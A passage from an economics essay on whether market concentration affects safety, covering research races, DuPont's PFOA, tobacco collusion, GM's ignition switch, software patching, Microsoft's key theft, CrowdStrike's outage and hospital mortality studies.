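The study measured development, not safety. Some of the abandoned drugs might have had fewer side effects than the ones they threatened, and others might have been dangerous. The study does, however, test the idea that firms with fewer rivals use the extra time to be careful. It found no sign that buyers slowed down. They mostly either stopped overlapping projects immediately or continued them at about the same pace as other purchased projects.

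### Scientists who race to publish

The best evidence that racing itself lowers quality comes from structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Drug designers use these shapes to find molecules that will bind to a protein. Two teams often work on the same protein without knowing how far the other has got, and the first to publish gets most of the credit.

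*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures the quality of protein structures using a public database, which scores each structure on how detailed the data are, how well the model fits them and how many unlikely features it has. The paper also estimates each protein's scientific potential by predicting citations from facts known beforehand, such as which organism it came from and how many earlier papers discussed it. Proteins near the top of that scale were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom. Scientists also finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

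Important proteins may be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, since larger proteins are more difficult. Size predicted quality well, but adjusting for it reduced the effect of potential by only about 10%. The pattern also held among projects by the same senior scientist, so it wasn't just that careless researchers chose famous proteins.

They then looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to solve many different proteins and share the results. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other laboratories, so they had less reason to fear losing a race. If difficulty alone explained why work on important proteins was worse, the drop in quality should have been as large for these groups as for other laboratories. It was much smaller. The difference between the two drops is an estimate of the effect of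 racing.

Hill and Stein also used the fact that human proteins attract more races than similar proteins from other species. In a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists, they asked some to imagine that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project and others to imagine that probably nobody was.

| Comparison | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High- and low-potential proteins, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
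| The same, minus the difference at the public groups | over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins | about 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: rival likely or unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

The public groups may have cared somewhat about priority too, in which case 0.4 is too low. The survey avoids the problem of difficulty because it randomly assigned which scientists imagined a rival, but it records what they say they would do rather than what they actually do. Its results were broadly similar among more than 8,000 researchers in other fields.

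Scientists hurry even when the reward for winning isn't enormous. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that races to publish first are not winner-take-all. Teams that came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and their papers received 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*.

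This supports the claim that racing makes people less careful, but gives less support to reducing the number of competitors. In the survey, having one likely rival rather than none was enough to cut the planned time by about a third, but the survey did not test whether five rivals are worse than two. The public groups did better work on important proteins because they had different goals and rewards, even though other laboratories could still compete with them.

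Later work recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost on these proteins, but scientists usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971.

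## Companies that hid the hazards of their products

Merck played down the heart risks of Vioxx, and Boeing kept information about MCAS from the FAA. Each knew more about the hazard than anyone outside the company. Market concentration could make such secrecy more common, because a dominant firm has fewer rivals with the expertise to expose a hazard, funds much of the research on its own product, has more profit to protect and can afford long lawsuits. But small firms hide hazards too, and most of the detailed evidence comes from lawsuits against large ones.

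### What DuPont knew about PFOA

From 1951 to 2013, the chemical company DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. By 2003, the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the air, the Ohio River and landfills. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits to reconstruct what DuPont's managers knew.

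In the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew the chemical stayed in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA, and two had eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

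In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water around the plant and found PFOA in it. The company's business heads met that May to choose between giving up PFOA, incinerating the waste, and carrying on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured giving it up. The business heads chose to carry on, and DuPont more than doubled production.

The documents don't prove that anyone consciously decided to harm people. A memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, although the memo left out key findings. But DuPont avoided learning more. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

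### Did polluting pay?

Shapira and Zingales estimated what each option was worth in 1984, using interest rates of the time to convert later costs and profits into 1984 values.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from making Teflon with PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of people living nearby | at least $369 million |
| Legal sanctions DuPont later paid | about $100 million |
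| Building and running an incinerator | $18.8 million |

For society the incinerator was an easy choice, since it cost about a twentieth of the harm. The estimate of harm is also low, because it covers only six diseases among 70,000 people and leaves out environmental damage. But a company interested only in profit would compare the incinerator with the sanctions it expected to pay. It would skip the incinerator as long as

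cost of the incinerator > chance of being caught × sanctions if caught.

With these figures, polluting paid if the chance of being caught was below about 19%. The $18.8 million seems to be based on the incinerator running forever. If it had run only until 2013, it would have cost about $15 million and the threshold would have been about 15%.

The long delay was the main reason the threat of a lawsuit was weak. DuPont's largest payment, $670 million to settle 3,500 claims, came in 2017, 33 years after the meeting. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales used, that payment was worth only about $31 million in 1984. If DuPont had expected to pay for the full $369 million of harm, the incinerator would have been worth building even if the chance of being caught was only 5%.

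They argue that the chance must have looked smaller than 19%, because DuPont's defeat depended on four unlikely events. The victims found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Finally, the victims' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which led to the evidence for later claims. If the four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, all of them would happen about 6% of the time.

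This argument probably understates the risk DuPont faced, because the 6% covers only one of the ways it could have been caught. If there were four independent ways, each with a 6% chance, its chance of being caught would be about 23%, which is above the threshold. Some of the four events also had more effect on how much DuPont paid than on whether it was caught. The claim that polluting was profitable is therefore plausible, but it depends on a probability that nobody recorded at the time.

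The executives had even less to fear than the company. By the time the national press took an interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. In Klein and Leffler's model of reputation, every buyer learns of cheating by the next period, but here that took about two decades.

### Power over a town

DuPont's power as an employer did more to protect the secret than its share of any product market, and the HHI for Teflon would not measure that power. Local people depended on the company for work, and neighbours shunned the farmers who first sued. Local newspapers relied on its advertising. One employee later admitted he had kept quiet to protect the pay that supported his family. State regulators had few other places to work if they left government, and the one who signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out.

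DuPont also controlled most of the research. The US chemicals law of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, allowed companies to keep using existing chemicals unless regulators had evidence of a substantial risk. That evidence usually had to come from the companies. When tests found PFOA above DuPont's own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, the company raised the guideline to 150 parts per billion.

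Another company helped expose the hazard, but it was a supplier, not a competitor. In 2000, after one of its employees had taken concerns to regulators, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOA. Bilott learned of the chemical from that announcement. 3M had known about the hazard for decades, so a second company's knowledge of it did not bring quick disclosure. After losing its supplier, DuPont began making PFOA itself.

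### When cigarette brands advertised fear

Rivals would have won few customers by exposing DuPont's pollution, because it mainly harmed people near the plant. Cigarettes harm the people who buy them, so a company can gain by warning smokers about other brands. The economist John Calfee argued in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986) that American companies did this until regulators stopped them. Companies claimed that their brands caused less coughing or throat irritation than others, which reminded smokers that cigarettes were bad for them. As evidence about lung cancer spread in the early 1950s, makers of filter cigarettes appealed more openly to smokers' fears, and total cigarette sales fell in 1953 and 1954.

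In 1955 the Federal Trade Commission issued guidelines against unproven health claims, and cigarette advertisers went back to promoting taste and pleasure. After magazines published tar measurements in 1957, companies competed again to offer less tar. In 1960 the Commission persuaded them to stop advertising tar levels. Calfee concluded that the regulators had suppressed a useful source of bad news about smoking.

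His account shows that rivalry can lead companies to spread warnings that none would issue about its own product. The advertisements' effect on smoking is harder to determine, since newspapers were reporting the cancer research at the same time. The advertisements were also a poor guide to which cigarettes were safer. Lorillard promoted Kent cigarettes as protecting health while their filters contained asbestos. Smokers of low-tar cigarettes often inhaled more deeply or smoked more, so a low reading on a smoking machine didn't mean a lower risk.

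### The agreement after 1953

Six companies sold nearly all American cigarettes, which made it easier for them to agree on a common response to the cancer research. The heads of the largest companies met in 1953 to discuss how to deflect growing health worries, according to The Washington Times (2009). In January 1954, five companies promised in a newspaper advertisement to support independent research and publish the results. They also set up a joint research committee.

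The Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a law against racketeering. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) that they had defrauded consumers in most of the ways the government alleged. She found that before 1964 they had recognised the growing evidence of harm internally while denying it in public, and that executives and lawyers had directed their joint research. This arrangement protected the companies from their customers and also from one another, because a company that ran its own studies might have found that its brand was less harmful and advertised the fact.

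According to SourceWatch's *Gentleman's Agreement*, government lawyers also alleged that cigarette companies had a "gentleman's agreement" not to do biological tests of cigarettes in their own laboratories or compete over whose were least hazardous. The agreement seems to have been under strain by 1968, when Helmut Wakeham, a research executive at Philip Morris, argued that his company needed its own biological research. He believed some rivals were already expanding theirs.

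Kessler found that the companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents, but that the government had failed to prove they deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

Liggett, one of the smaller companies, came close to selling a cigarette meant to be safer. In the 1970s its scientists added palladium and a nitrate salt to tobacco and found that the tar caused far fewer tumours on the skin of mice, although such tumours are an uncertain guide to lung cancer in people. Liggett never sold the cigarette. James Mold, who had led the project, later testified that the company's lawyers feared selling it would amount to an admission that ordinary cigarettes were dangerous. He also said Liggett's president had told him that Philip Morris had threatened to "clobber" the company. His account of the threat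 was second-hand, and Liggett denied suppressing a safer product.

Liggett eventually broke with the other companies. In 1996 it settled with several states, and in 1997 it admitted that smoking causes cancer and agreed to hand over internal documents. Kessler later exempted it from the penalties she imposed on the others. Liggett had only about 2% of the market by then, and a firm that small has less to lose from bad news about a whole industry. If such news cut the industry's annual earnings from $1 billion to $800 million, a company with half the market would need to raise its share to 62.5% to earn as much as before, while a company with 2% would need only 2.5%.

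A merger that absorbs the smallest firm may therefore remove the one most likely to disclose hazards. But although Liggett had less to lose from disclosure because it was small, that did not make disclosure likely. It kept quiet for decades, and when it did disclose what it knew, it was short of money and wanted to limit its liability.

Large legal budgets also helped the companies delay and limit their punishment. The government had hoped to recover about $300 billion, but the appeals court ruled in 2009 that the companies did not have to give up past profits. The companies then fought over the wording of the corrective advertisements Kessler had ordered in 2006, and the first did not appear until November 2017.

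### The GM ignition switch

General Motors (GM) had many strong competitors and about 18% of the American car market when it recalled the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars in 2014. A bump from a knee or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition switch out of the "run" position. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

GM took more than a decade to recall 2.6 million cars with faulty ignition switches, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Its staff treated stalling as a customer convenience issue and did not connect it with airbag failures. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version without changing the part number, so colleagues who compared older and newer cars didn't know the part was different. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning of costly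 verdicts.

MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that an expert for a law firm suing GM X-rayed two switches from different model years and found that they didn't match. GM then took several more months to begin the recall.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. He blamed ignorance and bureaucratic delay, not a deliberate cover-up. The problem had passed through many committees, but none took responsibility for it. Some employees said they took no notes at critical safety meetings, and GM kept many discussions secret for legal reasons, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*.

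The consumer advocate Ralph Nader argued in Time that the inquiry had ignored reports of deaths and injuries that GM had filed with the government. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges and admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to regulators from the spring of 2012 until February 2014. GM therefore seems to have been confused about the defect at first and to have concealed it later.

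GM initially linked the defect to 13 deaths. The compensation fund it set up accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. GM had counted only frontal crashes in which the airbags failed, while the fund also considered other crashes and accepted circumstantial evidence.

GM's market share does little to explain the delay. Its size may explain more, because nobody at GM put together what different departments knew. A merger could make that problem worse even if the market remained competitive. Rival car makers did nothing to expose the defect, although any of them could have bought a Cobalt and taken it apart. They had little reason to look and had their own defects to worry about.

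### Small firms with something to hide

Peanut Corporation of America was a minor supplier in a market with many others. Its managers shipped peanut products they knew had tested positive for salmonella and faked certificates saying the food was clean. The outbreak of 2008–09 sickened more than 700 people, and nine died. The New England Compounding Center, one of many pharmacies that mixed drugs to order, falsified cleaning records and sold contaminated steroid injections. The injections led to an outbreak of fungal infections in 2012, and at least 64 people died.

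The New York inspection stations were smaller still, and competition made them more willing to hide a car's pollution. A firm doesn't have to be dominant to conceal a hazard, and thin margins may encourage it to do so. A small company has fewer dollars of profit to protect, but a recall may threaten its survival, so its owners can have just as much reason to stay silent.

Investigators traced both outbreaks to their source within months, far faster than outsiders learned about PFOA. Salmonella makes people ill within days, and the cases form a pattern that health officials can recognise, while the diseases linked to PFOA take years to develop and have many other causes. The faster discovery therefore doesn't show that small firms are worse at keeping secrets.

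A fairer test would compare large and small firms whose products take equally long to cause visible harm. The asbestos industry comes closer to such a comparison. Johns-Manville was the dominant American producer, and in the 1930s its executives discussed with Raybestos-Manhattan, a smaller company, how to keep research on lung disease quiet. Raybestos-Manhattan had an interest in protecting the same market and did not use the research against its larger competitor.

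A company's size matters more after its concealment is exposed. Peanut Corporation and the New England Compounding Center went bankrupt and could not fully compensate their victims from their own assets, while the much larger DuPont could pay $670 million. Large companies can also try to shield themselves from liability. In 2015, shortly before the first trial over PFOA, DuPont moved the business that used the chemical into a separate company, though the judge made clear that this would not necessarily protect DuPont.

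### Hazards that stayed hidden

Researchers can study only the concealment that was discovered. If dominant firms are better at hiding hazards, more of their cases are missing from the record, and the known cases understate the danger of concentration. But lawyers prefer to sue companies that can pay, and journalists prefer to write about well-known ones, which could make large firms look worse than they are. Suppose one in ten firms of every size hides a hazard, and outsiders uncover half of the cases at large firms but only a tenth of those at small ones. Large firms would then appear five times as likely as small ones to hide hazards.

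In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks they had previously kept to themselves. According to Shapira and Zingales, companies submitted 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Many of the reports may have concerned minor risks, and the total doesn't show whether large or small companies had held back more. Matching the reports to each company's size and market share would test this better than comparing famous lawsuits, although it would miss companies that still didn't report.

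## Software vendors and security flaws

DuPont and the cigarette companies knew about the hazards they hid, whereas software vendors usually sell products with flaws that nobody has found yet. Some of these flaws, called vulnerabilities, let an attacker steal data or take over a computer. When someone reports a vulnerability, the vendor writes a patch, a change to the program that fixes it. Customers remain exposed until they install the patch.

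Buyers can't judge how secure a program is, because they rarely see the code and few could assess it if they did. Counts of known flaws are a poor guide because they also depend on how hard people have looked. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, counts 1,148 listed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and 550 in Apple's Safari. But Google pays outsiders to find flaws in Chrome, so Safari wasn't necessarily safer.

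Insecure software also harms people who never bought it. In October 2016 attackers used tens of thousands of hijacked cameras, video recorders and routers to flood an internet company with traffic, which cut many people off from Twitter and Netflix. Most camera owners probably noticed nothing, so they had little reason to pay more for secure cameras. Vendors also usually disclaim liability for most losses in their software licences.

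### Vendors that share a flaw

Products from different companies often contain the same vulnerability, because programmers reuse code. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) uses these shared flaws to test whether competition makes vendors release patches faster. It covers many kinds of software in 2000–2003 and finds evidence of two effects. The direct effect comes from rivals in the same market that share the flaw, since customers can compare how quickly each one responds. The indirect effect comes from vendors in other markets that share it, because when one of them releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and exploit it in unpatched products.

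*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the work, estimated the effects in days. Vendors released patches about 24 days sooner because of the threat that another vendor would reveal the flaw, and 52 days sooner on average because of competition for customers. Vendors with larger sales were also faster, by about 2.5 days for each 10% increase in sales. If that held for large changes, a merger that doubled a vendor's sales would speed up its patches by about 18 days. But if the merger also removed the vendor's last rival, this would offset only about a third of the 52 days lost.

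Patching speed, though, measures how well a vendor repairs its product, not how many flaws it shipped. In the model in *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than is best for society. With two firms, the one with the more valuable product releases it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, then spends more on patching. Fast patches in competitive markets may therefore partly make up for hasty releases. Customers can gain from earlier releases if the flaws do little damage before the vendor fixes them, but the monopolist's delay looks much better if the first attack can be disastrous.

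### Web browsers

Jo reached the opposite result on patching speed. She began with a model of browsers, which are free to use and earn money from the searches people make with them. The number of users is fixed, so a firm gains only by taking them from rivals. If all users are willing to switch, each firm's level of security is proportional to

√(n − 1) / n,

where n is the number of firms. That gives 0.50 for two firms, 0.47 for three and 0.40 for five, because an improvement wins each firm a smaller share of users when there are more rivals. But it gives zero for a monopolist, which has nobody to take users from. Loyal users weaken the incentive too. If three-quarters of them never switch, every firm's security level is half as high. The model therefore supports a market with few firms but strongly opposes a monopoly.

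She then tested this on 586 cases in which a browser maker patched a flaw between 2007 and 2016. Patches took an average of 100 days after the maker learned of the flaw. They came about 5 days sooner when the market had one fewer competitor, adjusting for the severity and type of flaw, the maker, the age of the software and a time trend. When she measured concentration by the HHI instead, patches came about 8.5 days sooner in a market 1,000 points more concentrated. Both results are significant at the 5% level. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses data from 2009–2018 and again finds faster patching in more concentrated markets.

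The 586 cases provide less information than their number suggests. Microsoft's Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of them, so the results largely describe how one company changed over time. The number of competitors also varies only from quarter to quarter, so the data cover at most 40 different market conditions. Any other change that affected Microsoft's patching over those years could be mistaken for an effect of competition, unless it followed a steady trend.

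Jo also concludes that a dominant browser maker patches more slowly than others, and that having fewer rivals speeds up its patching less. This result is fragile. It is significant in only one of her two statistical methods, and the coefficients imply that a dominant maker is slower only when the market has fewer than about five to seven browsers, depending on the version of the analysis. The average in her data was 6.8.

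The differences between vendors were larger than the effect of competition. Mozilla patched flaws in its Firefox browser about 24 days faster than Microsoft patched comparable flaws. Flaws that became public on schedule were also patched nearly 50 days sooner, which Jo interprets as evidence that the threat of disclosure makes vendors hurry. Part of that gap probably arises because the programmes that reported these flaws usually publish the details once a patch exists, so quick patches also cause early disclosure.

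### Patient data

Hospitals buy a lot of software, but they also make their own security decisions, such as whether to encrypt laptops and who may open a patient's file. Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012), in *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, studied about 200 data breaches that US hospitals reported between 2006 and August 2011. They counted the breaches in each of 381 urban areas and calculated each area's HHI from its hospitals' shares of beds.

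Areas with an HHI 100 points higher had about 5% fewer breaches, after adjustment for the number of beds, population, income and how long state law had required hospitals to disclose breaches. The estimate is precise (coefficient −0.052, standard error 0.009). Going from five equal hospitals to four, which raises the HHI from 2,000 to 2,500, would mean about 23% fewer breaches.

Some of that drop may come from having fewer hospitals. Gaynor and colleagues adjusted for the number of beds but not the number of hospitals, and going from three hospitals to two removes a third of the organisations that could lose data. This can't easily explain the whole drop, because their estimate implies 58% fewer breaches when three equal hospitals become two. But when they compared about 4,000 individual hospitals, the link between concentration and the chance of a breach was no longer significant once they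 adjusted for the size and income of the area. Hospitals may also differ in how many breaches they notice and report.

Gaynor and colleagues think hospitals under competitive pressure spend more on what patients can see and less on protecting data. They base this on Dorfman and Steiner's condition. In their sample, hospitals in more competitive areas were also more likely to train doctors or belong to a medical school, both expensive and visible signs of quality.

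The same reasoning could explain why Arora and colleagues found that competition speeds up patches. When several vendors share a publicised flaw, anyone can see which one fixed it first, but patients can't compare how two hospitals store their records. Competition would then improve visible security and take money away from hidden security. Jo's results don't fit this well, since browser makers also publish their patch dates. Perhaps few people choose a browser by those dates, while companies that buy server software consider them more closely.

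Regulators can set requirements for security that buyers can't see. Gaynor and colleagues suggest that hospitals might have to obtain a certificate showing that they meet a minimum standard, instead of only facing penalties after a breach. Legal pressure also seems to make vendors patch faster, as Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*.

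### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers had obtained a secret key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used to sign digital passes to its email service. With the key, they could forge their own passes.

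In its April 2024 review, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major incidents, blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, without setting up an automatic system. A second flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open the accounts of governments and companies. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. It had published a likely explanation in September 2023 and didn't correct it until March 2024, although it had realised much earlier that it lacked the evidence.

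The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It could do so because its more expensive licence included detailed logs of who had opened which emails, which many other customers didn't have. Microsoft was earning more than $20 billion a year from security products, so it could profit from customers' worries about security. After the breach, it agreed to give customers more logs at no extra charge.

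Microsoft's dominance probably helps explain why it could charge extra for basic logs and still keep its customers. Government departments depend on Windows, Office and Microsoft's email together, and replacing them would take years. But Amazon and Google are also huge cloud companies in the same concentrated market, and the board found that other large providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Concentration can't explain that difference. A bad experience seems to have mattered more, since Google rebuilt much of its security after Chinese hackers broke into its systems in 2009.

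Rivalry may have contributed to another failure at Microsoft. Andrew Harris, a former employee, told ProPublica in 2024 that he had warned for years about a weakness in a Microsoft login product, and that managers put off fixing it partly because they feared losing government cloud business. Russian hackers later used the weakness in the SolarWinds attack, which became public in 2020. This is one employee's account, but it resembles Boeing's resistance to simulator training because in both cases the company wanted to win a large contract and the buyer couldn't see the flaw.

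Microsoft began a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. Its chief executive told employees to choose security when it conflicted with other priorities, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to security goals. By September 2024 it said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the programme, and it had automated the replacement of signing keys. In April 2025 it reported that five of the programme's 28 objectives were nearly complete. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they measure effort more than results.

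Three months later, hackers broke into about 400 organisations through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that the company's first patch had not fully fixed. One incident isn't enough to judge whether the programme was working. The Trump administration had also removed one way for outsiders to find out when it dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025.

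### When everyone depends on the same product

A correlated failure happens when many users' systems fail at once because they depend on the same product. In 2003, Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security experts warned of this risk in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers, so a single flaw could expose almost all of them. They compared this to planting only one crop, which a single disease can wipe out. They also argued that a dominant vendor has less reason to make its product secure, and proposed that no operating system should run more than half the computers in a critical industry. The trade association that published the paper represented several of Microsoft's competitors, but that doesn't affect the paper's logic.

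Suppose 100 hospitals each depend on a software vendor, and each vendor independently has a 1% chance a year of a failure that shuts down all its customers.

| Number of equal vendors | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Hospitals shut by each failure | Expected hospital shutdowns a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4% | 25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 1 |

The expected number of shutdowns is the same in every row, so the expected loss would be the same too if each shutdown always cost $1 million. But a hospital that shuts alone can send its patients to another hospital, which is impossible if all 100 shut together. If each shutdown costs $5 million in that case, the expected loss with one vendor is $5 million a year, compared with about $1 million with 100 vendors. The single vendor would have to cut its chance of failure from 1% to 0.2% to match that.

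WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in May 2017, partly confirmed the warning. It attacked only Windows computers, and it disrupted hospitals in England and companies in many countries. But Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. As Jo notes, the case shows how far damage can spread when everyone uses the same product, but it doesn't show that dominance made the vendor careless.

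On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike caused a larger failure with no attacker involved. It sells a program that monitors computers for signs of attack, and it regularly sends out files that describe new threats. That day's file made the program try to read a 21st piece of information when it had received only 20, which crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

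Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of those that run Windows. CrowdStrike had less than a fifth of the market for such security programs, so an HHI would not have revealed the danger. But its customers were large organisations that many other people depended on, including, by its own count, more than half of the 500 largest US companies. When failures are correlated, who uses a product can matter more than the vendor's market share.

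The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost those 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, more than CrowdStrike's revenue of about $3.1 billion in its previous financial year. Delta Air Lines claimed losses of $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract limited any payment to less than $10 million. Stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike. Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed, and a few months later it was still keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers.

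A measure to protect competition may have made the outage possible. In 2009 Microsoft agreed with the European Commission to give rival security companies the same access to Windows as its own security products. Microsoft later said the agreement prevented it from keeping programs like CrowdStrike's out of the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. However, it could have moved its own products out of the core and offered everyone the same safer access. It began developing such an arrangement after the outage.

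### Can one large vendor be safe enough?

In the hospital example, a single vendor had to be five times as reliable to make up for the risk of shutting down every hospital at once. This may be possible because a vendor with 100 hospitals can pay for a team of specialists that none of 100 small vendors could afford. Arora and colleagues found that vendors with larger sales patch faster, which supports this argument, but Microsoft's stolen key shows that a rich company may still neglect an inexpensive precaution.

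Many vendors are also less independent than those in the example, because they share code. *The Attack of the Clones*, which tracked patches on 8.4 million Windows computers, found that vendors released patches for the same shared code up to 118 days apart. Lin, Hassan and Adams examined flaws that affected several vendors' products and found that the median delay between the first patch and the last was 35 days, and that some delays exceeded a year. During that time, attackers can use the first patch to learn how to break into the other products, whereas a single vendor could patch all the products on the same day.

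Releasing a patch quickly helps only if customers install it. According to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), the median time companies took to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. One attacker built a working attack nine hours after a flaw became public. Jo associates one fewer competitor with patches being released 5 days sooner, a small gain compared with those 43 days. A vendor that updates its customers' computers automatically can save them far more time, whatever its market share.

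But automatic updates also spread mistakes quickly, as CrowdStrike's did. Customers could choose to run an older version of its program as a precaution, but that setting didn't apply to the threat files, so customers who used it still received the faulty one. CrowdStrike has since begun to send such files to a small group of computers first. If it had stopped after sending the July file to 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Sending files to a small group first means that everyone else waits longer for protection against a new attack.

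## Hospitals: competition and patient deaths

Deaths in hospitals are far more common than airline accidents, so researchers can detect much smaller differences in safety. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, used records of 433,325 people who had heart attacks in England between 2002 and 2008, of whom 13.8% died within 30 days. The records included each patient's age, other illnesses and neighbourhood, so the researchers could allow for some hospitals treating sicker people. Governments have also changed competition rules for whole countries at once. These changes are close to natural experiments, in which an outside event changes competition for reasons unrelated to safety.

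Most of these studies count deaths after heart attacks, because prompt treatment saves lives and ambulances usually take patients to the nearest hospital, so a hospital can't improve its figures much by attracting healthier patients. Cooper and colleagues argue that competition helps emergency patients even though they usually don't choose their hospital, because hospitals competing for planned operations have to become better run. They cite a study of English hospitals by Bloom and others, in which heart-attack mortality was 0.66 percentage points lower where management was one standard deviation better. However, heart-attack deaths are only a rough guide to the rest of a hospital's work. Their correlation with overall hospital mortality was 0.33 in 2009, where 1 would be a perfect match.

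### Predicting where patients would go

Market concentration can affect a hospital's quality, but quality also affects concentration, because good hospitals attract patients. Suppose a city has two similar hospitals, equally far from most homes, and one is so much better that it treats 80% of the patients. The HHI is then 6,800, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that concentration had made the hospital good. A researcher can also make the opposite error and credit competition, because a good hospital may draw patients from distant towns and so appear to have many competitors.

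Kessler and McClellan (1999), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, avoided this by replacing actual market shares with predicted ones:

1. They estimated how a patient's choice depends on the distance to each hospital compared with its alternatives, the hospital's size, ownership and teaching status, and the patient's age, sex and race. They left out how good the hospital was and how ill the patient was.
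2. They used these estimates to predict each hospital's share of the patients from each postal area, and calculated an HHI from the predicted shares.
3. A hospital serves many areas, so they averaged the index over all the areas from which it would draw patients. They then gave each patient the average for the hospitals that people in the same area were likely to use, whichever one the patient actually went to.

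In the example, each hospital's predicted share is 50%, so the HHI is 5,000 however good either hospital is. Distance is used here as what economists call an instrument, which works only if it affects deaths solely through competition. A long ambulance journey can kill a patient, so Kessler and McClellan also adjusted for the distance to the nearest hospital.

"Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?" (Kessler and McClellan, 2000) studied 572,311 elderly patients who had heart attacks in 1985, 1988, 1991 or 1994. All were covered by Medicare, which mostly pays hospitals a fixed price per admission. The study compared each postal area with itself over time, as hospitals opened, closed or merged. In the 1990s, patients in the most concentrated quarter of areas were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the least concentrated quarter (standard error 0.69),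 or about one more death for every 70 patients. Hospital care also cost 8% more in the most concentrated areas.

The range of concentration was much wider than in the airline studies. The average HHI was 1,770 in the least concentrated quarter and about 6,350 in the most concentrated, higher than in an equal duopoly. The mortality estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.8 points. In the 1980s the gap was 0.84 points, small enough that it could be due to chance, and care cost slightly less in the most concentrated areas. Kessler and McClellan attribute part of the change to the growth of insurers that bargain with hospitals.

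Using predicted shares changed the cost result more than the mortality result. With a conventional HHI, the mortality gap in the 1990s was 1.81 points, but care appeared slightly cheaper in concentrated areas.

### Two reforms in England

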